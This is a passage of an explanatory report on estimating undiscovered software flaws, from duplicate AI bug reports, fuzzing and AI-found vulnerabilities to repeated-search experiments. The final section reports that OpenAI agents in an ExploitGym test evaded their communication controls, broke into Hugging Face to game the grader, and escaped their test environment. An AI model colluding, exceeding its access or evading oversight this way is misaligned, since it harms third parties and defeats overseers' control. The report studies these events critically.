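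They also found that Google's and Mozilla's own staff reported different types of flaw than outsiders did. In Firefox, outside researchers seldom reported flaws in the component that attackers exploited most often. This result rests on only 18 exploited flaws, but it suggests that agreement among well-meaning searchers may be a poor guide to what attackers find.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

In 2026, maintainers of open-source software began to complain about duplicate security reports. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, described the change in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in April. Two years earlier, the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week. In 2025 it received perhaps ten a week, and the additional reports were worthless ones written by AI. Since January it had received five to ten a day, and most were correct.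 Tarreau added that every day they now saw the same bug reported by two different people, which "never happened before".

Others said much the same that spring on a mailing list for open-source security. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that independent groups using AI were submitting the same flaw during the embargo, the period when developers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as Greg KH (2026), replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that kernel developers were seeing this within the few days a fix takes.

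The most useful figure comes from *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) by Bagnall, a developer of Samba, which lets other operating systems share files with Windows computers. Bagnall wrote that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were being reported more than once. Herr and colleagues used the same measure and found an overall rate of 12.7 percent.

In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds said that AI reports had made the kernel's security list almost unmanageable. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, he blamed "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI help as already public, because several researchers tend to report the same one to the security team, often on the same day.

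ROI AI (2026), a company that finds bugs with AI, however, saw little evidence of duplication. Its post *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* says it had sent a dozen or so reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. If a third of all valid bugs had a second finder, the chance that none of a dozen did would be under 1 percent. At the older rate of 12.7 percent, it would be about 20 percent. The company has an interest in the answer, and the project may not have checked for duplicates yet, but the company's experience suggests that duplication varies from project to project.

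This evidence is informal. Only Bagnall gave even a rough fraction of duplicates, and nobody explained how they decided that two reports described the same flaw. Overworked maintainers are also likely to remember the duplicates. Some of the reports that annoyed Torvalds described flaws that developers had fixed a week or a month earlier, which most of the older studies would have left out. Still, several people on different projects noticed the same change within two months, and the kernel developers took it seriously enough to revise their rules. Duplicates have very probably become much more common, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

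### Fuller coverage or similar searchers

Duplicates would have increased even if AI tools were no more alike than human researchers. If the kernel had 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find and each taking a week to fix, two or three reports a week would produce a match with the previous week's reports about once in three years. About 50 reports a week would produce two or three matches every week. The increase in reports could therefore explain most of the change from "never" to "daily".

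On this reading the duplicates are good news, because they mean searchers are using up the supply of undiscovered flaws. If all the flaws in Samba were equally easy to find and reports fell on them at random, a second finder for a third of the known flaws would mean that people had found just over half of the total.

That is almost certainly too optimistic. The browser data show that flaws differ greatly in difficulty, and many of the new reporters use the same tools. Both factors make a search look more complete than it is. Ablon and Bogart warned in 2017 that even deeply buried flaws could show a high overlap if researchers all used the same techniques. People who give similar models similar instructions may come close to that, and could all find nearly every flaw the models can recognise while all missing the rest.

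A direct leak is a less likely explanation. Some developers worried that AI companies might pass one user's discovery to another by training their models on it. As iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports, developer Greg Dahlman replied that embargoes last 14 days at most, far less time than it takes to train a new model.

Bagnall observed that the false reports about Samba had so far all been "invalid in their own ways", which slightly favours the optimistic reading. If AI tools agreed mainly because they shared habits, we might expect them to share some mistakes too. But there are many more ways to be wrong about a program than there are flaws in it, so false reports would rarely match anyway.

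Maintainers could learn more by recording which tool and model each reporter used. If two users of the same model report the same flaws far more often than users of different models do, much of the agreement comes from the tool. A better check is to have a second group search the same code by a very different method, such as reading it by hand. If a third of the flaws this group finds are new, the AI users had found about two thirds of what that method can find, however often they agreed with one another. Repeating one AI search many times on the same code would also show how much of the overlap a single tool produces.

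## Flaws that fuzzers and AI found in code experts had reviewed

The overlap between two searches gives only an estimate of what both missed. A later search sometimes provides direct evidence, by finding a flaw in code that experts had already checked. Fuzzers have found such flaws for years, and by 2026 AI models were finding them too, in some of the world's most widely used software.

### How a fuzzer searches

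Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, note that a fuzzer's generated inputs may be malformed. The simplest fuzzers generate them blindly. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input causes to run. (This is code coverage, which is different from the share of flaws found.) To test a program that opens pictures, it works like this:

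1. It starts with a collection of a few ordinary picture files.
2. It picks one and changes it at random, perhaps by flipping some bits or deleting a stretch.
3. It runs the program on the changed file. If the program crashes, it saves the file for a person to examine.
4. If the file made the program run code that no earlier file had reached, it adds the file to the collection. Otherwise it throws the file away.
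5. It goes back to step 2, often more than a thousand times a second.

Step 4 lets the fuzzer build on small successes, much as Thompson's search did with circuits. Suppose the program checks that a file begins with the right four characters. If it checks them one at a time, each correct character reaches new code, and the fuzzer soon finds all four. If it compares all four at once, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, and getting three right reaches no new code. Many modern fuzzers can get past this check, but harder versions of it still stop them.

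Fuzzers also detect only the kinds of faults they have been set up to detect, usually crashes. In 2026 an AI model found that wolfSSL, an encryption library, would accept a forged signature consisting of two zeros. A program that accepts a forgery keeps running normally, so an ordinary fuzzer would not detect the flaw. A fuzzer can also run flawed code without triggering the flaw. For example, a line that divides by a picture's width runs for every picture but fails only when the width is zero. And a fuzzer tests only the code that somebody has connected it to.

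*STADS* (2018) cites a slightly overstated argument that if a fuzzer finds nothing, however long it runs, we can't report with any confidence that there is nothing to find. By the rule of three used earlier for mock intruders, after a billion harmless random inputs we can estimate that the next one has at most about a three-in-a-billion chance of causing trouble. This estimate doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose inputs at random.

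### What each further flaw costs

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) measured how quickly the returns from fuzzing diminish. The study ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. It simulated eight machines by dividing the recorded times by eight, which assumes that the machines share the work perfectly, so it underestimates the computing power needed.

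More machines could find the same flaws much faster. On a standard set of 25 programs, 512 machines would need under a minute to find what one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes. But each additional flaw found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines.

Their explanation starts from a formula for the number of flaws, S(n), that a blind fuzzer should find after trying n inputs:

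S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here pᵢ is the chance that a single random input triggers flaw i. (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ is the chance that all n inputs miss it, so the bracket is the chance that at least one triggers it. The formula adds up these chances for all the flaws. Suppose a program has six flaws. One input in 10,000 would trigger the first, one in 100,000 the second, and so on down to one in a billion for the sixth.

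| Inputs tried | Flaws found, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.7 |
| 10 million | 3.7 |
| 100 million | 4.7 |

Each additional flaw costs ten times as much as the one before, because the easy ones have gone.

Böhme and Falk give an example on a larger scale. Google has been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose those machines stop finding anything, so Google uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month. Each new flaw therefore takes about 2.5 times as many machines as the last. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds anything at 15 percent or less. That looks too low, because 5 million is twice Google's 2.5 million, and five flaws per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling.

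The evidence is better for code coverage than for flaws, because each of the 25 standard programs contained only one or a few known flaws. The pattern has exceptions in both directions. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of the program in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, which reads structured text files, coverage grew slowly and then rose suddenly during a three-month run, so a fuzzer that seems to have finished may still reach new code.

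Groups of people seem to slow down less than fuzzers as they search for flaws. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as falling with a power of time. The exponent was between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for participants in a reward scheme. After ten times as long, the fuzzers' rate would have fallen to 1 percent or less of its original level, and the people's to about 40 percent. This is probably because new people bring new methods, while a fuzzer keeps doing the same thing.

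### An 18-year-old mistake in server firmware

Firmware is the first software to run when a computer is switched on. Most server firmware is based on an open-source project called EDK II. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* described a flaw in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network. Data centres often use this feature to set up servers in bulk.

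During such a start, the machine may receive network error messages, and EDK II copies each one into a space of 504 bytes. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) describes two mistakes in the copying loop. When a message is too long, the loop copies a number of bytes equal to the excess, instead of the number that fit. When a message arrives in several pieces, the loop also advances its writing position after each piece by the total length so far, instead of by the length of that piece.

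The first mistake is easy to miss even in a test. A 600-byte message that arrives in one piece is 96 bytes over the limit, so the loop copies 96 bytes, which fit. A 1,200-byte message is 696 bytes over, so the loop writes 696 bytes into a space for 504, and the last 192 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker on the same network could use this to run code before the operating system loads. In a laboratory, Google's engineers got a machine to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot, the feature meant to prevent that, turned on.

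The faulty calculation dates from April 2008. According to Anthropic, as relayed by Faisal, maintainers had since revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it. The security company Quarkslab found nine other flaws in the same networking package's code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, and published them in January 2024.

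Google's firmware team found the flaw in May 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Its system, built on Gemini models, cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach each one before an engineer reviews it. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. Anthropic takes the two discoveries as a warning that others may have found the flaw too. Faisal describes the discoveries as weeks apart, but by The Hacker News' dates they were about four months apart.

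Anthropic's explanation is that human reviewers missed the flaw because they tend not to ask what happens if an error message is abnormally large. That is plausible, since such messages are usually short, but it doesn't explain why the fuzzers missed it too, because overlong inputs are among the first things a fuzzer tries. Feeding long messages to this loop would very probably have caused a crash. The fuzzing projects had most likely connected their tools to other parts of the code, which would make this a gap in the testing more than a limit of fuzzing.

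### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. *php2shell* (Calif, 2026) credits the discoveries to OpenAI and the security firms Calif and Wiz. An OpenAI model did part of the work.

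*Picking apart PHP2Shell* (AndrewMohawk, 2026) explains both mistakes. In one case, PHP marked a slot in a list as ready before it had finished filling it. If a request reached its memory limit at that moment, PHP abandoned the request and began to clean up, and the cleanup read the half-filled slot as if it held real data. The other flaw affected PHP processes that handle many requests in turn. Such a process could keep a memory address from a finished request and use it later, when that memory might contain someone else's data.

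The first of these was a known kind of danger in PHP. Calif traces it to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a way to attack PHP servers through the memory limit and considered the exploit too serious to publish. People had 22 years to look for other places where running out of memory could do harm.

*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which funds some of the language's development, acknowledged that it had come across one of the two flaws in 2024 and that work on a fix had stalled for months. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that maintainers knew of the bug. *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026) gives a milder version of the Foundation's account, in which a developer saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024 but AI-assisted research didn't show how serious it was until August 2026.

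The developers may have known that the flaw let strangers take over servers and failed to act, or they may have seen only signs of a memory error and underestimated it, as experts had done with Sendmail and Apache. The second seems more likely, because exploiting the flaws was hard. Researchers at Wiz said it took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps" (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*).

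Even people who knew there were flaws to find could look in the wrong place. Rumours of the flaws spread before the fixes came out, and AndrewMohawk tried to work out what they were. The first guess was that PHP's code for tracking uploads kept two memory addresses after the memory had been released. This was close to one of the real mistakes but in the wrong place, since PHP had not released either piece of memory.

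A leaked attack tool made the rumours worse. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, wrote that the rumours were right about the severity and wrong about most of the details. The people who found the memory-limit flaw had tested it on a common server setup with the default limit, and the attack worked before any of the website's own code ran.

Describing a mistake in general terms can help find others like it. Bergmann (2026), in *The wrong crash*, turned what the two flaws had in common into a rule that software can test automatically: when a request ends, PHP must not keep any address that points to memory the request was using. Two weeks after the emergency release, a test meant to confirm a known bug crashed somewhere unexpected, and the check identified the variable responsible, which belonged to PHP's store of time zones. Bergmann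 had not been looking for this new flaw, which scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. PHP's developers fixed it on 19 November.

### OpenSSL and the browsers

OpenSSL and Chrome have had far more attention than EDK II. Böhme and Falk's standard set of test programs includes several versions of OpenSSL, and by 2020 Google's fuzzers alone had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome.

Anthropic's (2026) public ledger of AI-found flaws includes a critical one in OpenSSL. Programs can use OpenSSL to check a signed message, which normally includes a list of the methods used to condense its text before signing. If the list is empty, OpenSSL frees memory that still belongs to the program that requested the check. The program may then keep using that memory after it has been reused for something else. An honest sender would have no reason to leave the list empty, which may be why nobody had noticed the flaw.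 A fuzzer could easily produce an empty list, but it would detect a crash only if its test program used the memory again afterwards.

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model developed over a few months. Two of them, on Chrome and Safari, needed only one click from the victim. A third took over Linux machines without a click, a fourth got past the Android lock screen, and a fifth disabled Windows computers remotely. The browser attacks were chains of several steps. Building such a chain differs from finding a crash because each step has to leave the program in a state that the next one can use, as in the weird machines described earlier.

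### HAWK

HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard, and experts had spent two years publicly looking for weaknesses in it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

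The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of breaking a key. If a key should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, halving the bits reduces that to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times less work. The model found the attack late in the review process, but before anyone was using HAWK.

HAWK is the best case here of competent people searching hard and failing. Its reviewers were specialists who knew which design to attack and had good professional reasons to break it. Neither an absent maintainer nor a tool aimed at the wrong code explains why they missed the attack, and the actual reason is harder to establish. Sixty hours of a model's work is also difficult to compare with two years of review, because most reviewers divide their time among several candidates, and a model can try and discard ideas much faster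 than a person.

### Familiar mistakes and new methods

A reviewer who misses a flaw of a known type didn't check one place carefully enough, or didn't ask the right question there. Only a new method of attack shows that reviewers lacked an idea. The table classifies the six flaws described above whose causes are clear enough. It omits the browser attacks because each combines several steps that might belong in different rows.

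| Flaw | What went wrong | New method? | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDK II | Wrote past the end of a space in memory | No | Looked for and not found |
| PHP, two flaws from October | Read memory that was half filled or out of date | No | One seen in 2024 but not fixed |
| PHP time zones | Used an out-of-date memory address | No | Looked for and not found |
| OpenSSL | Released memory still in use | No | Looked for and not found |
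| HAWK | A weakness in the mathematical design | Possibly | Looked for and not found |

Five of the six flaws are familiar mistakes that nobody had found or fixed. The attack on HAWK is the only one that might involve a new method, and even that is uncertain, because a new attack on one design can use mathematics that specialists already know. "Looked for" also overstates what reviewers did in some rows, since a general audit is not the same as a search of that particular function.

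Anthropic's ledger, which labels about 95 public vulnerability records by type, shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Roughly two thirds involve reading or writing outside the proper area of memory, or using memory after releasing it. Most of the rest are well-known mistakes such as skipping a password check or failing to verify a certificate. Only one is labeled "other", and its title describes a buffer overflow, a kind of error that attackers were exploiting in the 1990s.

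The reviewers therefore mostly had the right concepts but did not apply them everywhere. This is less surprising than a lack of ideas, and it suggests the more ordinary remedy of checking more places. However, applying a known concept can still take imagination. Programmers know about buffer overflows, but a reviewer of the EDK II loop still had to imagine an error message more than twice as long as the space provided for it.

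The record may also understate new methods. Models learn from past reports of flaws, so they may be best at recognising the kinds of flaws those reports describe. The people who check their findings will also accept a familiar error more quickly than an unfamiliar one.

### How much the discoveries prove

Attackers have exploited few of these flaws. The security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. The rate for all vulnerabilities was about the same, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

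This is good evidence that AI-found flaws are not unusually dangerous, though with only 14 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. The evidence is also early. When attackers did exploit a flaw, they did so an average of 80 days after publication. The largest AI search programmes began only in April and May, so many of their discoveries had not been public for that long by the end of June. In any case, as with Spectre, a lack of attacks has little bearing on whether reviewers missed something.

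False reports are a weaker objection to these cases than to AI-written bug reports in general. Sabin notes that many such reports have turned out to describe minor bugs or no bug at all. Anthropic's ledger shows that a report's reliability depends heavily on who has checked it.

| Stage, at 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
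| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real. But Anthropic pays for the reviews, and the count of real flaws includes some that others had already reported and some that maintainers may decide not to fix. The firms also prioritized the most serious findings, so the rate may not apply to the remaining 31,600 or so findings, about 83 percent of the total. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without this check and warns that some may be false.

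For findings that are still secret, the ledger contains only a hash, a code computed from the details. Anyone can later check the details against the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the details when it posted the hash, but not that the flaw is real. The dates in the ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the posting date. The low number of fixes is not evidence of false reports, because writing and releasing a fix takes time and many projects depend on a few volunteers.

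The main cases have better support than the average entry in the ledger. Google and Anthropic found the EDK II flaw separately, and the project's maintainers fixed it. The security company watchTowr reproduced the PHP memory-limit flaw. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme because of the attack on it, so they presumably thought the attack was correct.

Neglect explains some of the misses. EDK II's networking package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 the project ranked it first among the unmaintained packages that needed attention. A long-lived flaw in such code is only weak evidence about what experts can see. But this flaw was already about 15 years old by mid-2023, and auditors kept examining the package after that. Neglect explains Chrome's flaws even less well, because Chrome has a large paid security team, rewards for outsiders who report flaws,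 and thousands of machines testing it around the clock.

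## Experiments that repeat AI searches and compare what they find

A flaw found in reviewed code shows that the reviewers missed it, but there is rarely a good record of where they looked or how hard. Experiments can provide such a record. In 2026, several research groups had AI models search the same code repeatedly and recorded what each search found.

### Ten identical runs

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that IBM Research built from past security fixes. The researchers turned the fixes into 1,033 rules. One rule, for example, is that text from outside must not reach a system command without proper quoting. The scanner lists every place in a program that matches a rule, discards the obviously safe ones with simple checks, and has an AI model judge the rest.

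One experiment ran the same AI search ten times, with identical settings, on an old version of Pillow, a library for handling images. In each run, a small OpenAI model judged the same 8,115 places in the code. It flagged between 125 and 147 of them each time, but the lists differed a lot. The ten runs together flagged 243 places, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. A typical run flagged 55 percent of the 243, three runs combined flagged 76 percent, and five flagged 86 percent.

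The model thought these places were faulty, but nobody confirmed them as flaws. Pillow's later history gives a better test, because people have since disclosed 21 real vulnerabilities in that version.

| What happened to the 21 vulnerabilities | Number |
|---|---|
| The scanner never listed the place | 14 |
| The simple checks discarded it | 2 |
| The model judged it | 5 |
| The model flagged it in at least one of ten runs | 4 |
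| The model flagged it in a typical run | 1 |

Ten runs therefore raised the number found from one to four, and a thousand runs could not have raised it above five. Eight of the 14 unlisted flaws were of a type that no rule covered. In the terms used for the bank vault, the scanner's makers had not conceived of those eight, at least as something to scan for. Wu and colleagues conclude that repetition cannot make up for missing detection knowledge. IBM sells security software, but this result is easier to believe because it shows a weakness in IBM's own scanner.

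### Stable findings and stable mistakes

Snyk, which sells a code scanner, ran a similar test on ten small JavaScript programs. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude search each program five times, and compared their reports with the 44 flaws that Snyk's own product finds there. When a configuration found one of those flaws, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 cases, counting each configuration separately). Of the 161 reports that matched none of the 44 flaws, only 22, or 14 percent, appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared just once.

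The scoring exaggerates this contrast. A report matched one of Snyk's flaws if it named the right type of flaw, regardless of where in the program it placed the flaw. Two extra reports counted as the same only if they agreed on the type, the file and the line. If a model reported the same flaw the second time but pointed to a neighbouring line, the report would count as a repeat if it matched one of Snyk's flaws, but as new if it was an extra report.

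Consistency is also a poor guide to truth. In two of the programs, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query. In one of them, the query went to a dummy function that only printed it, so the report was wrong every time. The flaw in the other was probably real, and Snyk's product had missed it. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that their reference list is not a measure of truth. Their conclusion that customers should use models and scanners together suits a company that sells scanners, but the missed flaw supports it.

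Models can miss things just as consistently. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, publicly funded researchers at two Berlin universities, tested six models on four WordPress plugins with known flaws. In one plugin, no model found the flaw in 90 attempts with five prompts. The plugin cleans visitors' text to make it harmless, but a later step edits the cleaned text and can make it dangerous again. In the logs, the models that examined this code judged it safe because the text had been cleaned. Others may have skipped it because the flaw matters only if the site's owner turns on an optional setting.

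### Twenty-four searchers on one program

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran a larger comparison of 24 configurations, each pairing an AI model with the software that runs it. They work for Georgian, a Canadian firm that invests in software companies. Each configuration searched twice for flaws in about 150 files of a working program that passes requests to AI models from different providers. The flaws were not public, so the models could not have learned about them from published reports.

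The searches found 265 distinct security flaws that passed checks, which included review by a different model and a working demonstration of each new flaw. The most successful configuration, which used GLM-5.3, found 160 of them, or 60.4 percent, in its two runs. Thirty-eight of the flaws, or 14.3 percent, were each found by only one model.

Galea Curmi and Wilde take this as evidence that the models complement one another. The 14.3 percent figure is weaker support than it looks, because chance alone can put a flaw on only one list. If all 24 configurations were equally good and each had a 4 percent chance of finding a given obscure flaw, more than a third of such flaws would appear on exactly one list. The 60.4 percent figure is more persuasive, since even the best searcher missed 105 known flaws.

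Their data also allow a rare check on the capture-recapture estimate, which multiplies the lengths of two lists of flaws and divides by the number of flaws on both. We can apply it to two runs of the same model and compare the result with the 265 flaws known to exist.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 |
| Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 120 |
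| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 137 |
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 178 |

Every estimate is much too low, because two runs of one model mostly measure how much that model can find. Gemma's estimate is the worst because its runs were so consistent. The second run found everything the first had found plus four more flaws, so someone using only Gemma would have thought the search was complete when at least 242 flaws remained.

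Further experiments and checks confirmed 65 defects in addition to the 265, some of them ordinary bugs. None of the 48 main runs had any of these 65 on its final list. In 27 cases, a model had reported the defect and then rejected it when rechecking its own work.

A model can also examine flawed code and fail to report the flaw. For *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search 12 core parts of Windows without the source code. They counted 110 cases in which a model found a previously unknown flaw. In 77 of them, another model had examined the same function at least as early in its own search and never reported a flaw there. Across all the searches, the number of functions a model examined barely correlated with the number of flaws it found.

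### Separate agents against a group

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells the models it tested. In one arrangement, separate agents each searched an assigned section of 15 open-source projects. In the other, 45 agents with identical instructions shared a forum, chose where to search and reviewed each other's findings. Another agent decided which of the group's findings were new and valid.

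The separate agents found 21 flaws and the group found 266, including 12 that the separate agents also found. The group used about four times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Roughly half of its flaws were outside the core directories where the separate agents had been told to look. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. The group had a larger budget and more places to search, so the experiment does not show that talking to each other made the agents better at finding flaws.

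We can use the overlap to estimate how many flaws the core directories contain. Half of 266 is 133, so the estimate is:

21 × 133 / 12 ≈ 233

Together, the two methods found 142 different flaws there (21 + 133 − 12), about 61 percent of the estimated total, leaving about 91 that neither found.

Using 266 instead would give an estimate of 466, but this would be a mistake. The separate agents had no chance to find the flaws outside their area, so those flaws can't show how much the agents missed. One could defend 466 as an estimate for all the code the group could search, but only by assuming that the group searched the rest as thoroughly as the core, which nobody measured.

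The figure of 233 is rough. Even if it were exactly right, chance could easily have produced anywhere from eight to 16 shared flaws, giving estimates from 349 down to 175. The imprecision of "roughly half" adds some error, since a true share of 45 or 55 percent would change the estimate to about 210 or 256.

Using the same model for both methods probably also biases the estimate downward, as it did in the table above. But the group searched wherever it expected flaws to be easiest to find, while the separate agents stayed in their assigned sections. This difference may bias the estimate upward. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

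The safer conclusion is only that the search was unfinished. The group was still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggests the same thing without relying on a formula.

The comparison also included a weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to a reader's summary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, its agents found 14 flaws when working separately and 41 as a group, with three flaws in common. Even if all 41 had been in the core directories, three matches are too few for a reliable estimate. They would give a total of 191 flaws, but one more match would lower that to 144 and one fewer would raise it to 287.

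### Why copies search alike

Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", meaning that they often make the same choice where people would make many different ones. When 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other.

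In a search for flaws, the same tendency produces correlated search, in which searchers look in the same places or ask the same questions, so each new searcher adds little. Suppose an agent has a one in ten chance of thinking to test an unusually long error message. If 20 agents decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tests it is 88 percent. If all 20 always make the same choice, the chance is still 10 percent.

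The ten runs on Pillow show that real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. Dividing up the work also helps. The agents in Anthropic's group built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claudes.

Models from different companies may be less independent than they seem, though. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that errors rise and fall together perfectly, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.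 This evidence is indirect, because answering a set question is different from choosing where to look in a large program.

### More runs or a different searcher

More runs help when a searcher notices a flaw only on some of them. On Pillow, ten runs of the small model cost about $1,600, less than two runs of GPT-5.5. Together they flagged 97 to 99 percent of the places that each of three other models, including GPT-5.5, flagged in a single run. None of the three flagged more than four places that the ten runs had missed.

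Changing models seems to help most when the task leaves open what to look for. IBM's scanner had already chosen the places to check and the question to ask about each one, so a different model could only give a different verdict. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, the models had files to examine and a broad instruction to find any security problem, and their lists differed much more.

Wu and colleagues also ran a test that separates the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the method fairly well. They used an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL that contained 64 flaws disclosed later. IBM's scanner found 33 of them with one model, and adding the results from a second model raised the total to 35. Adding three other scanners, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa, raised it to 43. These scanners used different models as well as different methods, so the last eight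 finds may not be due to the change of method alone.

A second searcher may also help simply because it is better than the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the same Claude model caught 42.7 percent of them, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may not have come from variety. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a test of five models on 150 code reviews, adding a second model produced more false alarms and hardly any more real bugs. In 19 of the reviews, no model found anything.

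In wolfSSL, all the scanners together missed 21 of the 64 flaws. Four were in a header file and in handwritten assembly (low-level processor instructions), which none of the scanners could read. Another involved reusing a number that must be different for each encrypted message. No single line breaks that requirement, so a scanner that judges one place at a time would miss the flaw however often it ran. It would have to track what the program does from one message to the next.

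## What tests of AI systems have missed so far

Researchers could count how many flaws in wolfSSL each scanner had missed because the flaws were later published. Nobody has a similar list of the dangerous things an AI system might do. Testers usually discover a miss when a model does something they had not planned for. In July 2026 this happened to OpenAI and to a British government institute within three weeks, both times during a test.

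### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym is a set of hacking tasks, each requiring an AI agent to attack one program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with controls meant to keep them off the internet and stop them from communicating with one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

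Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the episode during six days at OpenAI and described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

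Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified flaw cannot be used to attack 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, so an agent assigned one of those programs could pass only by cheating. The agents soon worked out what the flags had to be. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flags. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not running such a check, and an agent could have passed just by handing in its flag.

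The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. Even so, over 90 percent of the 533 agents on the message board at that stage joined in.

ExploitGym measures what one agent can do to one program, so its score did not measure what a group might do. OpenAI's testers relied on the agents being unable to reach one another, but they had reason to doubt that assumption. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first unexpected messages between agents to May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator control of the internal service that the agents were using to communicate. On 4 July their heavy use of the service caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused several evaluations, dealt with the weakness that had allowed the takeover and switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages.

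OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. Within about 20 hours of the first new runs, agents were exchanging messages again. They later escaped their test environment through a separate flaw that OpenAI had not known about in the same service.

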